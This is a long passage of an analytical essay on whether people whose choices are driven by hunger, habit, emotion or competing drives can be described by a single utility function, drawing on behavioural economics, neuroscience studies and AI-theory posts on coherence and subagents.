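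The effect grows with intensity. Someone who is slightly sleepy may sensibly leave work early to catch up on rest. Someone who is very sleepy at seven in the morning may stay in bed and miss a meeting, even if they put the alarm clock across the room the night before to prevent this. At the extreme, people fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to. Loewenstein argues that intense visceral states crowd out almost every goal except relief. He cites cocaine addicts who reported that during a binge they thought of almost nothing but the drug, and that money, family and even survival stopped mattering. Milder states affect a narrower range of choices. Loewenstein expects a hungry person to be impatient about food, but to choose between money today and money next month much as a well-fed person would.

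Hunger can re-rank a person's priorities without making their preferences incoherent. Loewenstein writes the value of a meal as v(x, a, t), where x is the meal, a is how hungry the person will be when they eat it, and t is how long they have to wait. Someone can buy a sandwich at noon and refuse another at one o'clock without contradicting themselves, because the same function gives a sandwich a high value when they are hungry and a low one after they have eaten.

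A contradiction appears when the calm person has already taken the hunger into account. Suppose a dieter throws away a packet of biscuits on Sunday because he knows he will be hungry on Monday evening and thinks it better not to eat them then. On Monday evening he buys another packet. He has paid for two packets and will eat one, and he learned nothing on Monday that he didn't know on Sunday. In Loewenstein's terms, hunger has made the value implied by the dieter's behaviour differ from the value he thinks is in his interest.

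If the dieter simply failed to foresee how hungry he would be, he made a bad forecast and then corrected it. Such forecasts are often bad. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* (2013) summarises a finding that smokers who were not craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value one when the craving came.

*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) tested this with snacks. The experimenters asked 200 employees at banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. Some people chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. The delivery was also due at one of these times. A week later, the experimenters brought plenty of every snack and let people choose again.

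| Hungry when choosing in advance | Hungry at delivery | Chose an unhealthy snack in advance | Chose an unhealthy snack on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 39 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| No | Yes | 27 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Yes | No | 22 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| No | No | 13 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

People made some allowance for how hungry they would be when the snack arrived. Of those who chose just after lunch, 27 picked an unhealthy snack for an afternoon when they would be hungry, and 13 picked one for a time when they would be full. But their hunger when choosing also affected their choice, although it was irrelevant to what they would want in a week. Among people who would be full at delivery, 22 of those who chose while hungry picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 13 of those who chose while full.

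### Rewards that come close in time

The same experiment produced a larger effect that bad forecasting does not explain. Of the 99 people who had chosen fruit in advance, 70 switched to an unhealthy snack when it was time to eat. Only five of the 101 who had chosen an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. Even among people who were full on both occasions, 23 out of 37 switched, although they could have predicted their later appetite from their present one. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the desire is because they are feeling it, but they give in now and demand that they resist it tomorrow.

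Psychologists often explain such reversals by the way people discount delayed rewards. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that all vertebrates do so along a hyperbola. In the usual formula, the present value of a reward is

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the value the reward would have if it were available at once, D is the delay, and k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1 per day, which is far more impatient than most people are but keeps the arithmetic simple. The person can have 50 on one date or 100 three days after it.

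| Days until the 50 | Present value of the 50 | Present value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/14 = 7.1 |
| 2 | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/6 = 16.7 |
| 0 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 |

Ten days ahead, the person prefers to wait for the larger sum. Two days ahead, the sums seem equally good, and after that the person prefers the smaller one. The person would therefore pay a fee now to exchange the 50 for the 100, and another fee ten days later to change back. Only time has passed in between, so this is a contradictory override.

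Impatience alone does not have this effect. Someone who discounts every reward by 25% per day of delay also prefers 50 today to 100 in three days, since the 100 is now worth about 42. Ten days earlier, both values are smaller by the same factor. The 50 is worth about 2.8 and the 100 about 2.4, so they still prefer the 50. This person may regret being poor, but will never pay to reverse an earlier choice.

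Economists often use a simpler version, in which people multiply the value of everything that isn't immediate by a fraction β. Read and van Leeuwen illustrate it with a healthy option that gives 25 units of utility at once and 200 later, and an unhealthy one that gives 100 at once and 100 later. If β is one half and both options are available now, the unhealthy one is worth more, at 100 + 50 = 150 against 25 + 100 = 125. When both are in the future, β applies to everything, and the healthy option is worth more, at 112.5 against 100.

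The direct evidence for hyperbolic discounting is weaker than its popularity suggests. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, point out that most studies ask people several questions on a single day. In one of these, by Keren and Roelofsma, 82% of people preferred a smaller sum now to a larger one in four weeks, but only 37% preferred the smaller sum when both were delayed by another 26 weeks. Nobody in the study changed their mind, although the result looks like the reversal in the table. A boy whose girlfriend has a birthday in three weeks might want $100 now instead of $110 in four weeks, and also prefer $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26, without ever changing his mind about either choice.

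To find real reversals, researchers have to ask the same people again when the smaller sum falls due, and the few studies that do this disagree. Ainslie and Haendel offered patients in a substance-abuse programme some money on Friday or 25% more on Monday, and recorded 26 switches to the earlier payment and four to the later one. Sayman and Öncüler used a similar design with business students and found the opposite, with 29 switches to the earlier payment and 66 to the later. Read and colleagues suspected that people in these groups had influenced one another, so they questioned people separately by email. In their first experiment, 128 people chose between sums such as £20 and £21 a week apart, and made 44 switches to the earlier sum and 42 to the later. In the second, 201 people chose between gift certificates for $20 and $21, and anyone who chose the $20 when asked again would receive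 it within an hour. They made 19 switches to the earlier sum and 20 to the later.

Many of those who switched to the earlier sum also had reasons. One had just given notice at work and felt short of money, and another had remembered her husband's birthday. Their circumstances or information had changed, so these reversals don't show that their preferences were incoherent.

Defenders of hyperbolic discounting can reply, as Ainslie has suggested, that sums of money prompt people to calculate and hide their spontaneous preferences. Read and colleagues, though, see no reason to treat impatience as more fundamental than patience. A gift certificate is also a poor substitute for a temptation such as chocolate, because people can't eat it. But if preferences reverse for chocolate and not for money, the passing of time probably doesn't cause the reversals.

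Loewenstein's explanation is that nearby rewards stir up appetite. People can usually see or smell the things they can have soon, and he notes that biscuit shops blow the smell of baking into shopping malls. In experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, children could have a small treat at once or a better one if they waited. They found waiting harder when either treat was in view, even though the delay was the same. They waited longer if the experimenter told them to think of chocolate bars as little brown logs. A hyperbolic formula contains only amounts and delays, so it cannot account for either result.

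A well-known study of childbirth shows why it matters whether a change of mind comes from temptation or from learning. Christensen-Szalanski found that most of the pregnant women he asked wanted to avoid anaesthesia, but most changed their minds during labour. Loewenstein reports that women who had given birth before also changed their minds, and takes this as evidence that people underestimate even pain they have already experienced. But Read and colleagues report that the reversals occurred almost entirely among first-time mothers. If Read and colleagues are right, most of the women who changed their minds had learned how much labour hurts, and their change of mind was reasonable.

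### Habits

A habit can determine an action without any strong feeling. The standard test for habits is outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the test in detail. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets less appealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by making it ill after it eats them. They return the rat to the lever but deliver no pellets, so that it can't learn anything new from pressing. A rat that pressed in order to get pellets should now press less. Moderately trained rats do, but extensively trained rats keep pressing.

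Researchers who build learning algorithms have a possible explanation for this, which the forum post *The Human’s Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* takes from the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. A model-based system represents what each action leads to and works out which outcome is best. A model-free system stores only one number for each action, roughly the average reward that followed it in the past. After each attempt it adjusts the stored value Q by the rule

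new Q = Q + α(r − Q),

where r is the reward that has just arrived and α is the speed of learning.

Suppose a pellet is worth 10 to the rat and α is 0.1. After long training, Q for the lever is close to 10. Then the pellets become poisonous and are worth −10. The model-based system predicts that pressing leads to a pellet, which is now bad, so it stops at once. The model-free system still has a stored value of 10 for the lever, because that value doesn't include any information about which reward produced it. During the test, when pressing brings no reward, the value falls to 9, then to 8.1, and takes seven presses to drop below 5.

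In 2005 Dayan, Nathaniel Daw and Yael Niv proposed a reason why a brain would use both systems. Searching through possible consequences makes good use of limited experience, but it takes effort and introduces errors. Stored averages are quick to use but unreliable until the animal has had a lot of practice. If the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain, control will pass from planning to habit with training, as it does in the rats.

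Dayan adds a Pavlovian system, which produces built-in reactions such as approaching food and withdrawing from pain. In one experiment, animals approached food even though it moved away whenever they did so and would have come closer if they had retreated.

Most habits agree with what a person wants, and they save people from having to decide every morning how to brush their teeth. Habits cause a contradiction when the action stays the same after circumstances change. For example, a woman driving to the beach on a Saturday might turn towards her office without thinking and have to drive back, spending extra time to reverse her own choice.

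Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to produce such habits in people. De Wit and colleagues report five attempts. In one, 74 Cambridge students pressed a foot pedal whenever a white square signalled that an electric shock to one wrist was coming. Some had two practice trials with each signal, and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist in plain view and recorded whether students still pressed the pedal for that side. In the other attempts, people worked to avoid a loud noise or to earn points or snacks, with up to three days of practice. Some people kept responding for things that were no longer worth having, but this was never more common after long practice than after short practice.

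Two of the five were attempts to repeat the only published experiment in which extra training had made people less sensitive to devaluation. De Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy people may plan well enough to suppress the habits they have formed. They also note that the volunteers in the earlier experiment had lain in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made planning harder. Two studies also found no relation between how much people rely on model-free learning and how they perform on the devaluation test. The stored averages may therefore be a poor model of human habit, even if they describe the rats well.

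Later experimenters hurried people, on the theory that habits are faster than plans. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave volunteers 1,440 practice trials over six days to learn whether to answer each of four coloured buildings by phone or by bicycle. The researchers then told 28 of them that two of the buildings now required the other response. With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, they were right 89% of the time for the unchanged buildings and 64% for the changed ones. With more time, most of the difference disappeared. Another 29 people had to withhold their response to buildings whose rewards had become worthless. They managed this about 83% of the time even in the shortest interval, and extra time helped little.

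*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) also found that extra practice biased people towards the practised response when they answered within about a second, and that this bias had largely disappeared by three seconds. Such habits could make someone press the wrong pedal in an emergency, but someone deciding whether to change careers has ample time to correct them.

Everyday habits may be stronger, since people have repeated them for years. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, and up to 254 for some people. They also describe a field experiment in which people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate more even when it was stale, though not when they watched in a meeting room. Long-standing habits can therefore override taste in a familiar setting, but a change of setting may be enough to stop them.

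### Emotion as an interrupt

Some emotional influence is compatible with maximising utility, although Premise 1 treats emotion as an obstacle to coherent choice. The handbook chapter *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior* distinguishes the emotions people expect an outcome to cause from those they feel while deciding. Utility theory allows an investor to turn down a risky share because she expects to feel miserable if it falls, since she is treating misery as one of the consequences.

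Emotions felt at the moment of decision can also be useful. In 1967 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that a mind that attends to one thing at a time must be able to interrupt itself to serve many needs. A man writing a letter, for example, has to stop if he smells smoke, even if he hasn't finished. Simon identified emotion with this kind of interruption, which lets an agent switch goals when another becomes more urgent and return to the first afterwards.

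An interrupt of this kind re-ranks priorities in response to new information. It produces a contradiction only if it works badly, for instance if the man's fear returns every ten minutes and he repeatedly calls and cancels the fire brigade. Loewenstein thinks the same signals help at moderate strength and do harm at high strength. Moderate fear makes people take precautions, but extreme fear can leave them unable to move. At the other extreme, children born unable to feel pain are in constant danger of injury, and their parents have to watch them all the time.

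The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients who had lost some of their emotion after damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. They seemed to choose less consistently, the opposite of what we would expect if emotion were mainly a source of incoherence. One of them, known as EVR, kept his raw capability as far as tests could measure it, and still scored well above average on intelligence tests after surgeons removed a tumour. But he became far less effective. He lost his jobs and his savings, and could spend hours deciding where to eat, comparing menus and seating and driving past restaurants to see how busy they were.

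Damasio, Antoine Bechara and colleagues devised the Iowa gambling task in 1994 to reproduce these problems in the laboratory. A player starts with $2,000 of play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty.

| Deck | Payment per card | Penalties in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
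| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tended to try all the decks and then settle on C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B. In a later experiment, healthy players' palms began to sweat more before they drew from the bad decks, apparently before they could explain what was wrong with those decks, but the patients' palms did not. Damasio concluded that bodily feelings steer people away from some options by marking them as dangerous.

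Critics have challenged each step of this. In 2004, Maia and McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that most of those who chose well already knew which decks were better, so they didn't need an unconscious warning. Fellows and Farah noticed that decks A and B pay well at first, before the large penalties arrive, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When they reordered the cards in 2005 so that the penalties came sooner, patients with ventromedial damage played as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have trouble changing a learned preference. A 2013 review by Steingroever and colleagues found that healthy players often favour deck B too, presumably because its penalty is rare. The task is poor evidence that people need bodily feelings to choose well, though the patients' difficulties in ordinary life are real.

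*Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (Camille, Griffiths and colleagues, 2011) measured coherence more directly, using the revealed-preference test that economists apply to shoppers. People with ventromedial damage failed it more often than others did.

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) reinterpreted this finding in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*. Kable had also worked on the 2011 study. They compared 13 people with ventromedial damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. Each participant chose between artworks, between brands of chocolate and between gambles. For one set of items, participants faced each pair 15 times so that the researchers could apply the inequality that Regenwetter and his co-authors use to tell cyclic preferences from changeable ones.

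When each pair appeared only once, 9.9% of choices by people with ventromedial damage were cyclical, compared with 5.7% for healthy people. But when the choices were repeated, none of the 39 tests on people with ventromedial damage found a significant violation of the inequality, while five of the 60 tests on healthy people did. The damage seems to make a person's ranking less stable without making it cyclic. With only fifteen repetitions, though, the tests could have missed small violations.

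These results count against the idea that emotion mainly disrupts an otherwise coherent mind, since damage to a region involved in emotion made choices less steady. They do not isolate emotion as the cause, because the region also contributes to memory, learning and imagining the future. Ciaramelli, Bianconi and colleagues (2021) note in *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation* that damage to this region makes people discount future rewards more steeply, which could disrupt their plans even if their emotions were unaffected.

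However, *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* (2014) reports that patients with one form of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that can blunt emotion, did not make the usual pair of choices that violates independence. This may be because healthy people choose the certain prize to avoid the regret they foresee if they gamble and win nothing, while these patients do not foresee that regret. But the disease also affects how the brain processes rewards, and the same patients made risky choices in another task. Less emotion may remove one kind of inconsistency and still leave a person worse at managing their life.

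### Whether the brain uses one scale of value

A person choosing between an apple and ten minutes' rest can compare them by converting both into amounts of a single quantity. Levy and Glimcher reviewed brain-imaging studies in 2012 and argued that the human brain does this. Their evidence was that activity in the ventromedial region rises with the value people place on rewards as different as food and money. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had already reported similar evidence in 2006 from recordings in monkeys. They found single neurons whose firing followed how much a monkey valued an offer of juice, whichever juice it was.

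Hayden and Niv argued against this view in 2021. Researchers infer how much an animal values something from what it chooses, so brain activity that helps produce a choice, or that rises with attention to a likely choice, may look like a signal of value. Animals could also learn what to do in each situation without calculating what anything is worth, and people could compare two options feature by feature, as Tversky's students did with their gambles. On this account, economists use value to summarise behaviour, and the brain need not contain any such quantity.

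Evidence from patients makes it unlikely that a single brain region holds the scale. Pelletier and Fellows (2019), in *A Critical Role for Human Ventromedial Frontal Lobe in Value Comparison*, note that some patients' results conflict with the idea that the ventromedial region combines every kind of value. They propose that it has a narrower role, in evaluating objects whose worth depends on how their features fit together. *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023) adds that the inconsistencies that follow damage are small, that some studies do not find them, and that patients still make decisions readily.

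Yu and colleagues think that several brain regions, including the striatum and the hippocampus, contribute to valuation, so that others can compensate when one fails. They take the patients' transitive choices as support for this, since choosing only by simple rules would not guarantee transitivity. But their experiment can't exclude such rules, because some of them produce a consistent ranking. People who repeatedly see the same five chocolate bars may also remember their earlier choices and repeat them. Vaidya and Fellows (2020) acknowledge in *Under construction* that it remains unclear how the brain combines an option's features into a judgement of its worth.

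## Whether a mind with overrides can have one utility function

Even if the brain has no common scale of value, one utility function might still describe what a person chooses. Premise 2 denies this for people whose decisions contain overrides. For example, a woman has resolved to save money. On calm days she puts part of her pay into savings, but on angry days she buys things she had decided not to buy. Whether a utility function fits her depends on what the function is allowed to take into account and on what she does about her anger.

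### Why some function always fits

The AI researcher Rohin Shah explains in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) how to construct a utility function for any behaviour whatsoever. Take an agent's complete policy, which is a rule that gives its action after every possible history of events. For a history h and an action a, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy picks a after h, and 0 otherwise.

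The agent scores 1 at every step, and an agent that ever acted differently would score less, so the agent maximises U. For the saver, U is 1 when she saves on a calm day or spends after a quarrel. If she had instead saved after quarrels and spent on calm days, another function of the same kind would have fitted her equally well.

Premise 2 is therefore false if taken literally, but this is not evidence that people are coherent. Shah applies the same construction to a robot that constantly twitches and to an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, and neither seems to want anything. The description fits them as well as it fits the saver, so we learn nothing about her from it. We also can't use it to predict what she will do, because we have to know her actions before we can write the function down.

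The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has more content than this because it concerns outcomes that can appear in more than one choice. Tversky's students had cyclic preferences only if a gamble counts as the same option whichever gamble it is paired with. If "gamble a when the alternative is b" and "gamble a when the alternative is e" are different options, the cycle disappears, and any other cycle can be removed the same way.

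Shah's function describes what the agent does, but the agent could hardly use it to choose. If the saver makes one yes-or-no decision a day, a year has 2^365, or about 10^110, possible histories, and a table that scored each one separately would not fit in any brain. Shah expects an agent with an explicit utility function inside it to pursue goals most of the time, because such a function has to be relatively simple.

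### Restrictions that give the claim content

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examines what one must add to the claim to make it informative. He imagines an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If its utility function ranges over states of the world at a moment, the agent has wasted $150, assuming it could have stayed where it was. If the function ranges over entire histories of the world, the agent may simply like round trips. Similarly, if the saver pays one fee to lock her savings away and another to get them out, she may just enjoy moving money between accounts.

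The obvious remedy is to define the function only over outcomes, such as how much money she has, what she owns and how she feels. Ngo objects that this excludes some sensible aims. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years, and the state of the world at any one moment may not show whether this has happened. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

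A person also can't return to exactly the same state. The traveller comes back to San Francisco older and with new memories. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later is not strictly inconsistent, because the second offer comes with a memory of refusing the first. Observers therefore have to group outcomes by the features that matter to the person, and no theorem determines how to do this. The saver might say that she cares about keeping her resolution, which is a fact about history, but probably not that she cares about moving money back and forth.

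The function must also stay the same over time. Ngo points out that the axioms apply to preferences at a single moment, so they allow an agent to have a different utility function a week later. Finally, the function must be simple enough to predict choices beyond those used to construct it.

Ngo later lost confidence in his exact definitions, though not in his broad argument, and he would give up on formal coherence as a way to predict behaviour. But the restrictions turn premise 2 into a claim that could be true or false, namely that no stable and fairly simple utility function over outcomes fits a person with overrides. Deciding which outcomes count as the same still takes some judgement.

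### Anger as a circumstance

Loewenstein's function for the value of a meal takes hunger into account, and one can treat anger in the same way. A utility function is state-dependent if the value of an outcome can vary with the circumstances in which it occurs. The statistician Leonard Savage excluded this in his theory of choice under uncertainty, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, summarise before dropping the restriction. In Savage's theory, the value of an act x is

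Σ p(s)u(x(s)),

where s runs over the possible states of the world, p(s) is the probability the person gives to s, and x(s) is the outcome of the act in that state. A state-dependent function replaces u(x(s)) with u(x(s), s), so that the same outcome can be worth more in one state than in another.

Suppose the saver's function gives these values to two uses of £50.

| Use of the £50 | Value when calm | Value when angry |
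|---|---|---|
| Saving it | 10 | 10 |
| An evening out | 6 | 14 |

She saves when calm and goes out when angry, and the same utility function describes both choices. If she thinks there is a 30% chance she will be angry on Friday, a non-refundable booking for Friday evening has an expected utility of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 14 = 8.4, and committing herself to save the money has a utility of 10. Keeping the £50 at hand and deciding on Friday has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 14 = 11.2, which is higher than either.

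The saver should therefore refuse a free offer from her bank to block her spending on angry days, because the block would reduce the value of her Friday from 11.2 to 10. If she accepts, the table does not describe her, because accepting implies that on a calm day she ranks an angry evening out below saving. The dieter who threw away his biscuits on Sunday did something similar.

A state-dependent utility function makes it harder to infer what someone believes. Suppose we double the saver's probability of anger from 30% to 60%, halve the values in the angry column, and scale up the calm column to offset its lower probability. All her choices stay the same. An observer who saw only those choices could not tell whether she expects to be angry often or cares a great deal about going out when she is angry.

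The observer also needs evidence of her anger besides the spending, for example from asking colleagues about the quarrel. Otherwise the observer could explain any purchase by saying she must have been angry, and the utility function would be as uninformative as Shah's.

### Drives that each hold a veto

Drives may also conflict at the same moment. Someone who feels both cautious and tempted may be unable to rank saving against spending, in which case her preferences are incomplete. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, show how to represent such preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. For any lotteries p and q, the person likes p at least as much as q exactly when

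the expected value of u under p is at least its expected value under q, for every function u in the set.

If the functions disagree about which lottery is better, the person does not rank them. Dubra and colleagues prove that transitive preferences have a representation of this kind if they satisfy independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity, and if the set of prizes meets a technical condition, as any finite set does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility" in 1944 but did not develop it. The representation can also include moods. Nau shows in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that a set of state-dependent functions can represent incomplete Savage-style preferences.

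John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, proposes in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a person who cannot rank two options keeps whatever she has. He compares her to a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. Suppose the saver has £100 and can use it in any of three ways, each with one score for security and another for enjoyment.

| Use of the £100 | Security | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
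| Old savings account | 2 | 1 |
| New savings account | 3 | 2 |
| Coat | 1 | 3 |

The new account pays more interest and allows withdrawals at any time, so it scores higher than the old one on both security and enjoyment. She accepts a swap only if it raises at least one score and lowers neither, so she will move her money to the new account. She will not withdraw money from either account to buy the coat, because that lowers security, and if she already has the coat, she will not return it for a refund, because that lowers enjoyment.

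These preferences cannot form a cycle. Every swap she accepts raises some score and lowers none, so if a series of swaps brought her back to where she started, some score would have to be higher than itself. But no single utility function fits her, because it would have to rate the coat exactly as good as both the old account and the new one, although she prefers the new account.

Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles, even if they depend on how the agent reached its present situation. For example, a traveller may prefer New York to Boston when he comes from Washington, but Boston to New York when he comes from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats New York reached from Washington and New York reached from Philadelphia as two different states. He suggests that human behaviour approximates the choices of such a committee in most situations. He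 would also bet that a full brain scan would reveal several optimisers that negotiate with one another, though he doubts that this is the whole picture. The result about committees is not evidence for that bet, because it concerns only which descriptions fit an agent's choices.

Vetoes explain inaction better than they explain overrides. They can explain why a woman leaves money in her current account for a year when she can't bring herself to invest it or spend it. They explain the saver less well, because the saver moves money in both directions. A reader of Wentworth's post makes a similar point about people who act against their better judgement, and compares them to groups of subagents in a tug-of-war for control.

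Incomplete preferences may still explain some of the noise in experiments. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a person who has to choose between options she cannot rank may pick at random, and so reverse her choice when the same options come up again. She will look irrational to an observer who assumes she has a complete ranking.

### Whether vetoes are stable

Wentworth later changed his mind about incomplete preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that an agent with vetoes can do better by its own standards if it gives up some of those vetoes. Their example is two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. John refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to swap anchovy for pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. Both would gain if each sometimes let the other's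 swap go through.

The saver could do the same by adopting a rule that sometimes lets her exchange the old account for the coat, and the coat for the new account. Suppose that without the rule she ends up with the old account 40% of the time, the coat 30% and the new account 30%. She sets the rule's probabilities so that 10 percentage points move from the old account to the coat, and another 10 from the coat to the new account.

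| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Old account | 40% | 30% |
| Coat | 30% | 30% |
| New account | 30% | 40% |
| Average security | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Average enjoyment | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Both averages rise because she ends up with the coat as often as before and with the better account more often. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to commit themselves to more complete ones, and that agents lack this reason only if some utility function can represent their preferences.

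They list several weaknesses in the argument. The agent has to look ahead when it adopts the rule, yet accept or refuse each swap without thinking about later ones. This makes sense if something else, such as a designer or evolution, sets its preferences in advance, but is odd if the agent chooses the rule itself. John and David also need the same beliefs about which offers will come up. A person faces a further difficulty, because the saver may adopt the rule when calm and ignore it when angry, whereas John and David could at least hold each other to their agreement.

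Sami Petersen replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that an agent can avoid such losses without completing its preferences if it looks ahead and compares whole plans. Under his rule, the agent follows a plan only if no other available plan was better at the outset. Suppose the saver has the new account and knows that she can exchange it for the coat, and later the coat for the old account. She may keep the new account or stop at the coat, because she does not rank these against each other. But she may not go on to the old account, because keeping the new one was a better plan.

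Petersen also considers whether such an agent's preferences gradually become complete. He imagines a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water and arbitrarily sets off towards the hay. Anyone watching can now predict where it will end up, but this does not mean that it preferred the hay. He proves that if no unforeseen options appear along the way, the agent's preferences do not become any more complete, and that if some do appear, there is a limit to how much more complete its preferences can become.

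Wentworth and Lorell are right that a veto applied to one swap at a time can leave an agent worse off than it needs to be. Petersen shows that the agent can avoid this by planning ahead, even without a single utility function. Gustafsson (2022) nevertheless uses money-pump arguments to defend every axiom of expected utility theory. All these arguments concern what a rational agent would do, so they do not settle whether people's preferences are complete.

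### Successive selves

Suppose now that the saver's bank charges £2 to lock her savings and £5 to unlock them. Every Sunday, when she is calm, she locks them. Every Wednesday, after a quarrel, she unlocks them, but her anger passes before the shops open and she buys nothing. She pays £7 a week in fees without gaining anything.

No stable utility function over her savings and her money fits this. Let u(locked, −2) be the value of having her savings locked and being £2 poorer than at the start. Her two choices imply that

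u(unlocked, −7) > u(locked, −2) > u(unlocked, 0).

She would therefore have to prefer unlocked savings and £7 less to unlocked savings and the full amount, although she likes having more money.

Treating anger as a circumstance does not solve this. A state-dependent function gives money spent in anger on Wednesday the same value whether she is choosing on Sunday or on Wednesday. But she pays on Sunday to prevent the spending, so its value must be lower than that of saving, and she pays on Wednesday to make it possible, so its value must then be higher. The only function that fits both choices also depends on when she chooses, and therefore changes over time.

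A woman like this is in effect two agents who take turns controlling what she does. Each agent may satisfy all the axioms while in control. If so, premise 2 is false of the woman at any given moment but true of her over a month. Hyperbolic discounting produces the same pattern, except that an approaching reward, rather than anger, triggers the switch.

A person can change aims without repeatedly paying to undo her own decisions. A woman who saves for a house for ten years, then loses interest in owning one and spends the money on travel, has also had two utility functions. She may regret the years of saving, but she changes her mind only once. The earlier saver's aims alternate, and she can foresee this. She could blame a bad forecast if it had happened once, but not after it has happened every Wednesday for a year.

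### Other objections to utility models

Some critics think utility functions are the wrong tool for describing people even when no such conflict arises. In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Kaj Sotala takes up Van Gelder's 1995 complaints that utility theories do not explain where a person's values come from, why those values change, or how people deliberate, including why they choose differently when they think for longer.

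As an alternative, Sotala describes decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993. In this theory, a person's attention shifts at random between the possible consequences of each option. Each consequence that comes to mind adds to the preference for one option or the other, and the person chooses when one option has a large enough lead. Habit can give one option a head start. Consequences also get more attention as the time to act approaches, and this effect differs between gains and losses.

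In a simplified version of how this might work, the saver thinks at each moment either of her savings goal or of what she wants to buy, and each thought adds one point to that side. She thinks of her savings goal 60% of the time when she is calm, but only 40% when she is angry.

| Lead needed to decide | Chance that she saves when calm | Chance that she saves when angry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 60% | 40% |
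| 3 points | 77% | 23% |
| 5 points | 88% | 12% |

Thinking for longer makes her choices more consistent and more likely to match her resolution when she is calm, but it makes her more likely to spend when she is angry, because more of her thoughts are then about the purchase. On this model, she would do better to wait until her anger passes than to think for longer while she is angry.

In decision field theory, each consequence still has a fixed value, and if attention did not fluctuate, the theory would reduce to ordinary expected utility. Sotala acknowledges this and suspects that an even better theory would let the values themselves change. If decision field theory is right, people have something like a utility function as a component, but apply it so unevenly that it does not describe their choices well. By contrast, a utility function describes Shah's twitching robot perfectly, although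 the robot need not contain one.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has a different objection, which *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) reconstructs. In the example, a diner tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still finds neither tastier. The two desserts are therefore not equally good, as with the student's choice between music and surgery. Ignorance can't explain this, since the diner knows how each dessert tastes to her. Chang calls such options "on a par", which she distinguishes from being impossible to compare.

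Chang's diner breaks the completeness axiom in the same way as the saver with her coat and two accounts, so a set of utility functions can represent the diner's choices too. On Chang's account, as Goodman explains it, a person can give herself a reason to choose an option by committing to it. The saver's resolution may have been a commitment of this kind, if saving and spending were on a par until she made it. Her angry purchases would then break that commitment without contradicting any earlier ranking. But hard choices like the diner's are not overrides, because she is calm and no drive or habit is acting against her considered aims.

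*Contra "Strong Coherence"* proposes replacing fixed goals with values that influence decisions only in certain contexts. On this view, saving matters to the woman on payday and hardly at all after a quarrel. One can write this as a utility function U(x, c), where x is an outcome and c is the context in which she evaluates it. This differs from a state-dependent function, in which her mood is part of what she evaluates. With U(x, c), she may give the same angry evening out a low value on Sunday and a high one on Wednesday.

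A mind that works this way can still be effective in familiar surroundings. Suppose two people walk to the bank by way of the bridge and the square. One wants to reach the bank the whole way. The other wants only to reach the bridge, and once there wants only to reach the square, and from there wants to reach the bank. When the bridge is open, they take the same route. If it is closed, the first looks for another way across, while the second may have no reason to.

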